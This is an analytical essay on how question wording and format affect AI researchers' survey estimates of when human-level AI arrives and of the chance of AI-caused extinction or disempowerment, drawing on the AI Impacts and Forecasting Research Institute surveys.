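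They also don't report how each person's two catastrophe answers compare, although they have put the anonymised data online. The average change per person can still be estimated from the published means, because it equals the difference between them. Since the versions were assigned at random, the people who got the general version had probably answered the overall-impact question much like everyone else. If so, they raised their own figure by about 7 percentage points on average, in a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. The paired answers would show whether everyone changed their answers a little or a minority changed them a lot.

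The closest thing to a published comparison of individuals comes from a very different group, an audience at Harvard. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked this audience the general version before and after a discussion of a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. The researchers added an assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges instead of a blank box. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 chose the same range, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

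Persuasion probably explains most of the upward moves, since Soares had spent 13 minutes arguing that AI is dangerous. The downward moves give a rough estimate of random inconsistency. If it moves as many people up as down, it changed about 12 of the 89 answers. That is a low rate, but the answer ranges were up to 20 points wide and would have hidden many smaller changes. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and their median answer before it began was in the 40% to 60% range. They were more likely to have a view already than researchers who opened a survey about "the future of AI progress".

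### Extinction and disempowerment

AI Impacts has never asked about extinction and disempowerment separately, so none of the figures in the table is an estimate of the probability of human extinction alone. Grace and colleagues nevertheless present the three versions of the question under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?"

AI Impacts thinks there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up a small part of the total. In the write-in comments it read, a number of respondents described outcomes that were similarly bad or disempowering, and some mentioned risks other than extinction. Its anecdotal impression is also that AI researchers commonly express more concern about other issues. AI Impacts gives no counts, and people who write comments may not be typical, so this is weak evidence of what the other respondents had in mind. But it is the best available, and it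 suggests that "a 5% chance of human extinction" is a poor summary of the results.

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* guessed that much of the "extremely bad" category meant disasters on the scale of human extinction, because the two questions added in 2022 had medians of 5% and 10%. The 2022 means, 14% and 15.7%, supported that guess. The 2023 means support it much less, and the matching medians add little, since two medians can both be 5% when the means are 7 points apart.

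Part of the gap might come from disempowerment itself. A researcher could expect humans to permanently lose power to AI systems that treat them well, and rate that future "on balance bad" or even "on balance good". The outcome would then count towards the general version but not towards "extremely bad", so giving the general version a higher answer would be coherent. But this should have produced a large gap in 2022 as well.

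A future survey could randomly assign respondents to one of three questions, asking about extinction, disempowerment, or either outcome. If people were coherent, neither separate mean would be higher than the combined mean, and the two would add up to at least as much as it. Research on unpacked descriptions suggests that they might add up to much more, because each outcome would get respondents' full attention. Subtracting one separate mean from the combined mean would then give too low a figure for the other outcome.

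### The robustness argument

Thousands of researchers answered four differently worded questions, and the medians were 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. AI Impacts concludes that the median view puts at least a 5% chance on extinction or something similar, and calls this finding "robust across question variants". It reasons that the median for the broader question should be at least as high as the medians for the narrower ones. For example, if the median is 5% for catastrophe within a century, it should be at least 5% for catastrophe at any time. Grace and colleagues add that answers were similar across survey rounds, regions, and academia and industry.

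The reasoning about minimums works only if people answer narrow and broad questions consistently. Applied to the loss-of-control version, it implies a median of at least 10% for catastrophe by any route, but people asked about that directly gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts claims only the lower figure, which fits both results. Its reasoning still assumes that people answer consistently, though, and the loss-of-control answers give reason to doubt that.

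The answers to the four questions also aren't fully independent. Almost everyone who answered one of the three versions had already given a probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and could have repeated it. The rise in the mean shows that many people didn't, but some of the agreement between the medians may come from people remembering their earlier answer.

Even so, the claim that most respondents put the risk at 5% or more is well supported. On the overall-impact question, 58% of 2,704 people did so, too many to be explained by chance if researchers were evenly split. The median on every other version was at least 5% in both rounds. More precise claims lack that support, because the results varied with the question. In 2023, the share of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe ranged from 38% to 51%, and the mean ranged from 9% to 19.4%.

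The agreement between the medians is weak evidence that the respondents had formed views, because a shared habit of writing 5 would also keep the medians steady. The lower answers to the hundred-year version suggest that not everyone had this habit, but a large minority still could have.

AI Impacts also tested a fairly narrow set of changes. It varied the cause, the deadline and the number of outcomes, but it always asked for a percentage and never gave the probabilities of other rare events for comparison. AI Impacts notes that a similar 2019 survey by other researchers, which reworded the definition of HLMI, found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome.

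In 2023, AI Impacts tested a small change in wording in a survey question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half the respondents saw an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI models. Among 1,329 people, the addition made no detectable difference. An equivalent test for catastrophe might ask half the respondents for the probability that it happens and the other half for the probability that it doesn't. The two answers should add up to 100%, and any shortfall or excess would come from the wording rather than a difference in meaning. AI Impacts has not run such a test on catastrophe, but its two timing formats come close.

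## Randomised formats of the timing questions

AI Impacts asks when HLMI will arrive in two equivalent formats, and in 2023 one produced a forecast twice as long as the other. The pooled forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years among people who filled in years for fixed probabilities, compared with 34 years among those who filled in probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues combined the two to get their published date of 2047.

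### Twenty years or forty

The effect is already there in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve to them. Adamczewski gives these medians for HLMI in 2023:

| Probability named in the question | Median answer | Date named in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

Respondents who were asked how many years it would take for the probability to reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. Those who were asked for the probability at 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. The time to reach a 10% probability also doubled, from 5 years in the first format to 10 in the second.

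The comparison is fair even though different people answered each question. If half of all researchers would say that HLMI reaches a 50% chance within 20 years, those researchers must also give it at least a 50% chance by year 20. The median answer to the second question should therefore be 50% or higher.

The formats produce different answers even about retail salespeople, whose work is familiar to everyone, so the strangeness of forecasting HLMI may not fully explain the difference. According to Adamczewski, the median person in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance that the job would be automated within 20 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, only about 15% of people put the 50% date at 20 years or later. The median chance given for 50 years in the fixed-years format was 90%, but at least 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 90% date sooner than 50 years. In 2016, Grace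 and colleagues found a format effect in every forecasting question they asked and in their pilot studies.

That year the fixed-probabilities format shortened individual HLMI forecasts by about 29%, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found a larger effect in a similar 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They describe the forecasts as 57% shorter, but their figure is a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about 43%. They also warn that the result would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made. Still, the fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2022 and 2023, and a difference in the same direction in four consecutive surveys is hard to attribute to chance.

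Differences unrelated to format still show up in the answers. Among people who got the fixed-probabilities format, the average 50% date for HLMI was about 12 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, after trimming extreme answers. This shift suggests that the answers carry some information about events or opinion, as long as one compares answers given in the same format.

### Do the dates in the question act as hints?

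Zhang and colleagues leave the cause of the format effect open. It may arise because asking for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely presupposes that it will become that likely, whereas a respondent given a date can answer with a low probability and commit to very little. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI researchers.

Zhang and colleagues' tables contain some evidence that the dates named in a question affect people's answers. Besides HLMI, the 2016 and 2019 surveys asked about narrower milestones, such as a machine that folds laundry as well as a shop employee can. The fixed-years version of these questions named 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016 but 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019, so ten years went from being the nearest date to the furthest.

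The median chance of reaching a milestone within 10 years was higher in 2019 for at least 16 of the 18 milestones that the surveys shared. Across those 16, it averaged about 41% in 2016 and 71% in 2019. In the fixed-probabilities format, which had no dates to change, the results were much more mixed. The 50% date moved closer for 11 milestones and further away for 6, which makes three years of progress a less likely explanation for the rise. For laundry, answers in the two formats moved in opposite directions. The chance within 10 years rose from 55% to 80%, while the 50% date moved from 5.5 years away to 10.

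The 2019 question was also stricter, since it required someone to have achieved the milestone publicly, which should have lowered the chances. Each median comes from only 10 to 29 people, and the descriptions of some milestones changed, so no single comparison means much. But the overall pattern fits partition dependence. A person who spreads their probability evenly over the listed periods would give a milestone a 25% chance of being achieved within 10 years with the first list and 75% with the second.

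Partition dependence can't explain why the fixed-years format produces later estimates for HLMI. But the pattern does suggest that many respondents used the dates offered as a guide to a sensible answer, as people with no estimate of their own would have to.

### Every task against every occupation

The second effect is larger. Grace and colleagues report these dates from the pooled forecasts:

| Round | HLMI, 10% | FAOL, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% |
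|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(Elsewhere in the same paper, they give 2136 for the 2016 FAOL date.)

The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in both formats. In 2023, respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave medians of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave medians of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Neither the format nor the curve fitting can have created a gap that large.

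Grace and colleagues consider whether the gap between the HLMI and FAOL estimates might come from the instruction to assume no major disruption to science, which only the HLMI question included. On average, respondents gave about a 50% chance of HLMI and a 20% chance of FAOL by around 2050. If the instruction explained the whole difference, they must have expected disruption to prevent FAOL in three out of five of the futures where it would otherwise have arrived by then. That is hard to believe of a group in which 68% thought HLMI more likely to turn out well than badly. Some respondents may have had a war or a crash in mind, but probably not enough of them to move the date by decades.

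The occupation questions that precede the FAOL question are a more plausible explanation. Someone who has just estimated that a difficult job will take 100 years to automate can't consistently say that all jobs will be automated in 50. People who answered the HLMI question weren't reminded of the hardest cases in this way, and research on unpacked descriptions suggests that such a reminder can substantially change even experts' estimates.

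But respondents already give late dates for single occupations, before they have to consider all occupations. In 2016, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, but an AI researcher's job only in 109. For those educated in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. Both groups put this one job decades later than all tasks, although an AI researcher's work presumably consists of tasks. In 2023, the dates for AI researchers and surgeons were also later than the date for HLMI.

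AI research is a desk job, so the date respondents gave for automating it also counts against the explanation that people took "tasks" to be mental and "occupations" to include physical work, which slow progress in robotics would delay. When respondents in 2023 named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers (91) was in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences (77).

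A better reading is that "task" may suggest something with clear instructions and a clear end, such as translating a page, while a job includes working out what needs doing and taking responsibility for the result. A researcher could believe that machines will soon do anything people can specify, but that it will be far longer before they can run a laboratory. The two dates would then be consistent, although the HLMI question covers "every task" and working out what to do is also a task. Other respondents may have read "full automation of labor" as a world in which nobody has a job, despite the instruction to think about feasibility.

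The survey also allows a third estimate of timing, because it asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the rate each person reported, the median time to human-level performance would be 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. Progress in one research area is different from automating everything, so the agreement with HLMI may be partly luck, but it makes the FAOL estimate look like the outlier.

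Some fairly cheap experiments could separate these explanations. AI Impacts could give the disruption instruction to a random half of each group, or ask some people about FAOL without asking about the occupations first. Until then, it seems most likely that the gap arose partly because people understood the words differently and partly because the preceding questions influenced their answers. A pure wording effect, in which people understood the same event but dated it differently, may account for only part of the gap.

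### How the curves stretch the gap

The size of the gap, 69 years, is much less certain than its existence. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the average curves reached a 20% chance in 2031 for HLMI and 2051 for FAOL, 20 years apart. They reached 80% in 2110 and 2843, more than 700 years apart.

The FAOL date depends heavily on extrapolation. In the fixed-years format, the median chances were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve fitted to those three numbers reaches 50% roughly 150 years after the survey, although the last date in the question was 2073. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a gamma curve has to reach 100% eventually, so even a person who thinks the event may never happen is assigned a 50% date. The HLMI date depends much less on extrapolation, because the median answer had already reached 50% at the last date in the question.

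Averaging the curves can also hide a split among respondents. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found FAOL respondents in two large clusters, one giving chances near zero and the other near certainty. If half of a group is sure that something will have happened by 2100 and the other half is sure that it won't have, the average is 50%, though nobody thinks the odds are even. The 2116 date comes partly from averaging such opposed answers. HLMI answers were also spread out, but they didn't split as sharply.

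Averaging can also hide a gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In the published 2023 results, the 10% dates are 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, only ten years apart. In the raw data, the median 10% date was 5 years away for HLMI and 40 for FAOL in one format, and 10 and 50 in the other. A minority who thought FAOL might come very soon raised the average probability to 10% long before the median respondent's estimate reached that level.

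When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of a person's answers, the pooled forecasts hardly changed. Taking medians instead of averages changed them more, but FAOL was still forecast much later than HLMI. The processing left the format effect almost unchanged, since raw medians of 20 and 40 years became pooled forecasts of 17 and 34.

### Answers that contradict themselves

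Some of the discarded answers came from people who contradicted themselves. In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers from 206 people who had given a lower probability for a longer period, for example 40% within 10 years and 30% within 20. Another part of their appendix gives the number of people as 196, without explaining the difference. Both figures are about 7% of the 2,752 people whose timing answers they checked. In 2022 the share was about 5% (38 out of 711), and in Zhang and colleagues' survey it was about 4%.

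Many of these people probably misread the question. Some gave three chances that added up to exactly 100%, which suggests they were dividing a total among three periods instead of giving a running total. Suppose someone thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving in the first ten years, a 30% chance in the next ten and a 60% chance in the twenty after that. They should answer 10%, 40% and 100%. If they write 10%, 30% and 60%, the numbers rise and look normal, but the fitted curve will place HLMI's arrival too late.

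Only the fixed-years format allows that mistake, and it pushes forecasts in the same direction as the format effect. Grace and colleagues removed answers adding up to 100% only if the same person had also given falling chances in another question, so some cases must have stayed in the data. I doubt there were enough to explain a doubling. For retail salespeople, the median chances were 50% for 20 years and 90% for 50 years. These two alone add up to 140%, yet the formats still disagreed widely. Anyone can check the public data for rising answers that add up to exactly 100%.

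The other roughly 93% gave answers that were at least possible, but this is little evidence of whether they had a view beforehand. The three boxes are part of one question, and someone with no opinion about AI could still fill them with rising numbers.

A harder test is whether a person's answers to different questions are consistent. Someone with a general sense of how fast AI is moving should expect both HLMI and the narrower milestones early, or both late. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between HLMI and milestone forecasts in their 2019 sample. Each person had forecast only three milestones, and a date for laundry-folding robots may depend on facts that have little to do with HLMI, so a weak correlation would have been easy to miss. But if most respondents had based their HLMI date on an overall view of AI progress, some correlation should have shown up.

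In a smaller oddity from the 2016 results, respondents educated in Asia put the automation of AI researchers 109 years away, but the automation of all occupations, including AI researchers, 104 years away. Both questions were in the same block of the survey, so either some individuals contradicted themselves, or skipped answers and curve fitting produced the reversal.

### The same researchers three years later

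Zhang and colleagues' second survey of the 2016 respondents comes closest to testing whether individuals' forecasts are stable. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 and got 84 responses, 49 of which they could match to usable HLMI forecasts from 2016. Each person saw the same definition and format as before. The pooled 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, a shift that could easily be chance in a sample this small.

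The two formats look quite different when separated:

| Format | People | Question | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities | 27 | Years until 10% | 17 | 20 |
| Fixed-probabilities | 27 | Years until 50% | 47 | 40 |
| Fixed-probabilities | 27 | Years until 90% | 97 | 100 |
| Fixed-years | 22 | Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Fixed-years | 22 | Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
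| Fixed-years | 22 | Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

The fixed-probabilities medians barely changed, and a test on the individual answers found no sign of change (p = 0.86). In the fixed-years group, the chances people gave fell by half or more, and the same test gave p = 0.03. If news about AI had made researchers more sceptical, it should have done so in both groups. But with 27 people in one group and 22 in the other, the difference could be due to who happened to reply.

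In 2019, one group's median estimate was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, while the other group's was 10%. All the respondents had answered the question three years earlier and had had time to think about it since, but the gap between formats had grown.

Individual answers can also change a lot while the median stays steady. In the fixed-probabilities group, the mean 50% date fell from 453 years to 125, so at least one person must have brought their date forward by more than three centuries, yet the median moved by only seven years. Zhang and colleagues don't report how closely each person's two answers matched, which would be the most useful number here. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because researchers might have had good reasons to change their minds in the three years between answers.

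### From dates to catastrophe

AI Impacts has never asked researchers for the year in which the chance of catastrophe will reach a given level, such as 5%, so it is unknown how much, if at all, this format would change their estimates.

Errors about dates need not affect estimates of catastrophe. The overall-impact question is conditional on HLMI being developed, so a researcher who can't choose between 2047 and 2116 could still have a settled opinion about how it would turn out. Answers to the hundred-year version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question depend more on timing, because someone who expects powerful AI only after 2116 has little reason to see much danger before 2123.

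However, the same people answered the timing and catastrophe questions. AI researchers have watched their field advance, which gives them some basis for estimating dates, but no one has experience of AI causing human extinction. If a change of format can double their timing estimates, their catastrophe estimates are probably not much firmer.

Small percentages can't fall by many points, so the timing and catastrophe answers are more fairly compared in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The HLMI medians for 20 years differ between formats, and going from the lower (30%) to the higher (50%) multiplies the odds by 2.3. The catastrophe medians range from 5% to 10%, a 2.1-fold difference in odds. A format effect as strong as the one on HLMI would turn a 5% estimate into about 2% or 11%, depending on its direction, which would hardly look like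 a change of opinion.

The difference between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. For 20 years ahead, the medians are 30% and 2%, a factor of 21 apart in odds. No two catastrophe medians in the ESPAI are nearly that far apart.

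## Percentages, odds and other wordings tested in other surveys

AI Impacts has asked for the chance of catastrophe only as a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, has asked members of the public for both percentages and odds. Their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when it asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and showed them examples of rare events. The second estimate is 750,000 times lower than the first, whereas the ESPAI's catastrophe medians differ by a factor of two.

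### The odds experiment

The experiment was a sideline to a forecasting tournament. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. For comparison, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates fell between those of the two tournament groups.

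It then surveyed the graduates again in a different format. They read about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each risk.

| Group | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
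|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, odds with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the estimate for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that the same people had answered in both formats. The institute therefore changed three things at once: the format, the examples, and whether people had answered before. Someone who had just said 5% and then read about lightning deaths could reasonably suspect that the institute thought 5% was too high. Random assignment, as in the ESPAI, would have avoided that problem.

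The size of the drop is also less informative than it looks, because a median can change a lot as easily as it can stay the same. Suppose five people first answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. In the odds format, the first three answer 1 in a billion, 1 in 100 million and 1 in 15 million, while the other two keep their estimates at 1 in 10 and 1 in 2. The median falls 750,000-fold, but the mean falls only from 13.2% to 12%.

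Something similar seems to have happened in 2017, when Spencer Greenberg ran several studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, about the chance of human extinction within 50 years. According to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a forum post that reviews the studies, his medians ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, while his means ranged only from 11% to 18%. The highest and lowest medians, which differ 100,000-fold, came from two samples of more than 200 people who had read identical wording. Probably many people in each sample answered close to zero and many others gave ordinary percentages, so a modest difference in who replied could shift the median from one group of answers to the other.

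The institute asked the same people twice, so differences in who replied can't explain its result. But much of the drop might come from a fairly small number of people moving from the higher cluster to the lower one. The full distributions would show whether that happened.

### What the scale and the examples may do

Chances below 1% are awkward to write as percentages, and a person who thinks in whole percentages has to round them to 0% or 1%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) points out that such chances need decimals, and that expected frequencies such as "3 in 10,000" may work better.

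The bottom of the scale also distorts answers in a second way, which *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls an "end-of-scale effect". Errors near 0% can go much further up than down. Suppose 100 researchers all believe the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and each one's answer is off by up to 5 percentage points in a random direction. About half would land below zero and have to write 0, and the rest would write anything up to about 5%. The mean would rise to about 1.3%, but the median would stay near 0.1%. Random error alone can't turn a belief in a tiny risk into a median of 5%, because most people would have to err upward. They might do so if, as Baron and colleagues have proposed, people retreat from extreme answers when they feel they are missing information, as almost everyone forecasting human extinction is.

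Many people may start with a feeling that something is unlikely, rather than a number, and choose a percentage that sounds unlikely. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. In Karger's paraphrase, when an interviewer asked Khan about the chance of AI causing human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and then gave about 15%. Some surveys pair words with numbers in their answer options. In a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley, described in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was a "Slight possibility". Greenberg, by contrast, offered eighteen options, six of them below 1%.

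People often see odds used for lotteries and freak accidents, so the format may make them think of tiny probabilities. Some readers also take 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500. A respondent who made that mistake while trying to report a serious risk would write a large X in "1 in X" and appear unconcerned. The institute's list probably prevented some of these mistakes, since it showed a coin toss at 1 in 2 and a future president at 1 in 10 million.

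But the list may have supplied the answers too. Both odds medians are close to the president example. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in follow-up work the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest one left. He was unsure whether they were badly miscalibrated or just trying to say that the risk was very low. Either way, they took their number from the page, as the hypothesis of unformed views predicts. Although they had no probability in mind, they may still have had a settled opinion that extinction is about as unlikely as anything they can think of.

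Examples can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, but after hearing the figure for lightning, changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. This raised the estimate at least 14-fold and brought it much closer to the right answer, about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person and one question, and lightning is a much closer comparison for bee stings than for human extinction. Still, the institute can test which format works best in the same way, by trying each one on rare events whose frequency is known. By 2024 it had begun a large experiment to do this, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking do produce more accurate answers.

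No such test can settle which answer about extinction is right, and the odds answers aren't obviously better. Putting extinction from any cause at 1 in 15 million over most of a century requires extraordinary confidence about wars, pandemics and technologies that don't exist yet, and the median college graduate probably didn't have grounds for that.

### Could a researcher's "5%" mean something far smaller?

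If AI researchers answer as the graduates did, the ESPAI's headline figure could be an artefact of the percentage scale. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives several reasons to doubt this.

Grace's first reply is that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. The ESPAI answers partly support this, since a quarter of respondents to the 2022 overall-impact question entered 0% for the worst outcome. But this reasoning applies only if the respondent starts with a tiny number and rounds it. Someone who starts with a feeling that catastrophe is unlikely could write 5 as easily as 1. The college graduates were also free to write 0 or 1, and their median for extinction from any cause was 5%.

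Grace also asks whether 10% stands for less than 2% if 5% stands for less than 1%, and what 50% would then stand for. Many respondents gave these higher answers, and they can hardly all have meant a minuscule chance. This is the best of the replies, but it supports the higher answers more than it supports the median. On the general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question in 2023, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. If all of them meant what they answered and the other 53% meant practically zero, the median would fall to practically zero. The mean would fall only from 16.2% to about 13.5%, assuming that the answers of those 53% had averaged no more than 5%.

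Grace thinks it would be strange for the true distribution to have many answers above 10% and few around 5%. Greenberg's surveys make it seem less strange. In the sample where half the people answered 0.00001% or less, the mean was still at least 11%. Members of the public seem to be split in this way when the options let them give very small answers, though AI researchers may not be.

Grace's third point is that, to her knowledge, the effect has been seen only once, and that even if it proved common, the odds answers might be no more reliable. She is right about reliability, for the reasons above, and still more or less right that the effect has been seen only once. The institute's follow-up with a shorter list came from the same research programme and tested the examples more than the format. Greenberg's medians show that the public will give tiny estimates in another format, but he didn't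 compare odds with percentages. Nobody seems to have published a replication with AI researchers. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters.

Finally, Grace expects that if people who were shown other rare events stuck to their lower estimates, those who had thought most about AI would also give lower estimates, and they don't. This assumes that anyone who thinks hard about AI will eventually compare its risks with rare events such as lightning strikes, but a researcher could study the dangers of AI for years without making that comparison.

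Experts may well be less sensitive to the format than the public. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for AI-caused extinction shows that people with practice in forecasting do use fractions of a percent. Many of the tournament's participants also had firm views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did little to move either side. But even if the 750,000-fold effect were a thousand times weaker among AI researchers, it would still turn their 5% into 1 in 15,000.

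Researchers who answered 10% or more therefore probably did not mean a tiny probability, though some of those who answered 5% quite possibly did. It is safer to claim that a large minority of AI researchers see a serious risk than that the median researcher puts the risk at 5%.

AI Impacts could easily test how much of the effect comes from the examples and how much from the odds. It could randomly assign people to percentages or odds, and within each format show the rare events to half of them. In the percentage groups, the lightning example would read 0.0003%. The general version had 1,321 respondents in 2023, enough for four groups of about 330.

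### A format change that made little difference

Researchers' forecasts don't always depend on whether the survey names the year or the probability. That choice doubled the forecast time to HLMI in the ESPAI, but Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found no such effect in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning it could perceive or feel things from its own point of view. Each person was either given years and asked for probabilities, or given probabilities and asked for years.

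| Question | Researchers' median | Public's median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the dates at which the curves reached 50%. These dates did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.88).

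This result weakens the case for treating format effects as a measure of unformed views. Researchers surely have less to go on when they forecast machine consciousness than when they forecast machine capabilities. On average they rated their confidence at 52%, where 50% meant "somewhat confident". If unsettled views were enough to produce a format effect, there should have been a large one here.

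The two formats agree less well away from the middle, however. Half the researchers who filled in years expected the chance to reach 90% by 2100 or sooner, which implies a chance of at least 90% for 2100. Among researchers who filled in probabilities, the median for 2100 was 70%. The gap was wider among the public, with 90% by 2075 when they filled in years and 60% by 2100 when they filled in probabilities. As in the ESPAI, people who filled in probabilities seemed less sure that the event would happen than people who filled in years.

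One likely reason is that people who filled in years had no way to answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues warn may have made their forecasts too early. Anyone who sees more than a 10% chance that AI will never have subjective experience can't accurately name a year by which the chance that it will reaches 90%. When asked directly, the public gave "never" a median probability of 25%, so most of them were in that position. The researchers' median was 10%. Some ESPAI respondents wrote "never" when they filled in years, so the missing option can't explain the gap in that survey.

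Judging by the size of its statistic, the test also pooled the researchers with the public, so it would have missed an effect confined to the researchers. With those reservations, the study shows that the big format effect on HLMI isn't inevitable, though not that the two formats are interchangeable.

### A scale with no room at the bottom

Sometimes a survey has only one version of a question, and its critics have to guess how people would have answered another. This happened in November 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's first report included a question about three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could resolve most customer complaints. No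 scenario had AI making less progress.

Yarrow, a forum writer, objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that such a high floor could anchor people's answers. One of the report's authors replied that panellists had to choose the scenario "best matching" reality, so the slow one also covered anything slower, and that some people even thought the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, added that the answers gave little sign of a problem. The slow scenario got only 28%, so most panellists evidently didn't regard it as a high bar.

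Yarrow replied to Tereick that nobody can detect a wording effect from one wording. If the slow scenario had got 95%, defenders could have said that the panellists weren't swayed by the framing. If a high figure and a low one would both be taken as reassurance, the actual figure isn't evidence that the wording had no effect. Yarrow's argument seems right. Tereick later agreed that the question could have been better, perhaps with an option for progress slower than all three scenarios.

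It is unclear how much the missing option mattered. If the panellists were as drawn to an equal split as the decision analysts described earlier, adding a fourth scenario at the bottom would raise the combined share of the two slowest from 28% to about 32%. A description of stagnation might also remind panellists of reasons for slow progress that they had overlooked, which the formula doesn't capture. The author said the institute was testing the panel's sensitivity to framing and would publish the results.

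Yarrow and another forum writer, titotal, pressed a second objection. The institute had reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but it had asked them what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. A predicted share of the vote is different from a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The objection led the institute to rewrite the result, by early December, as a prediction about the panel's choices.

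One commenter who had defended the 23% as a probability had been a forecaster on the panel and admitted misreading the question. Misreading a question is different from having no opinion, because a person can have a considered view of AI progress and still give an answer that doesn't express it.

### Extinction by 2100 against broader and later harms

Grace suggests in the AI Impacts FAQ that "extinction" and "disempowerment" might bring different causes to mind. The ESPAI combines the two in one question, so its answers can't show whether they do. The institute's tournament did separate extinction from a lesser catastrophe, but defined the latter as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, not as disempowerment. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, from the causes in the tournament, at 20%, compared with 6% for extinction. Superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The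 experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters' for extinction but only about twice theirs for catastrophe, so the size of the disagreement depends heavily on which outcome is compared.

A later study by the institute shows a much larger change. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, presents it as a test of how far such collaborations can change people's beliefs. In Karger's account, the concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. (The institute's summary gives 20% and 0.12% for an "existential catastrophe".)

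The institute also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including extinction and cases in which AI halved the human population and made life much worse for the survivors. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics' answer had risen 300-fold, and most of the disagreement had gone.

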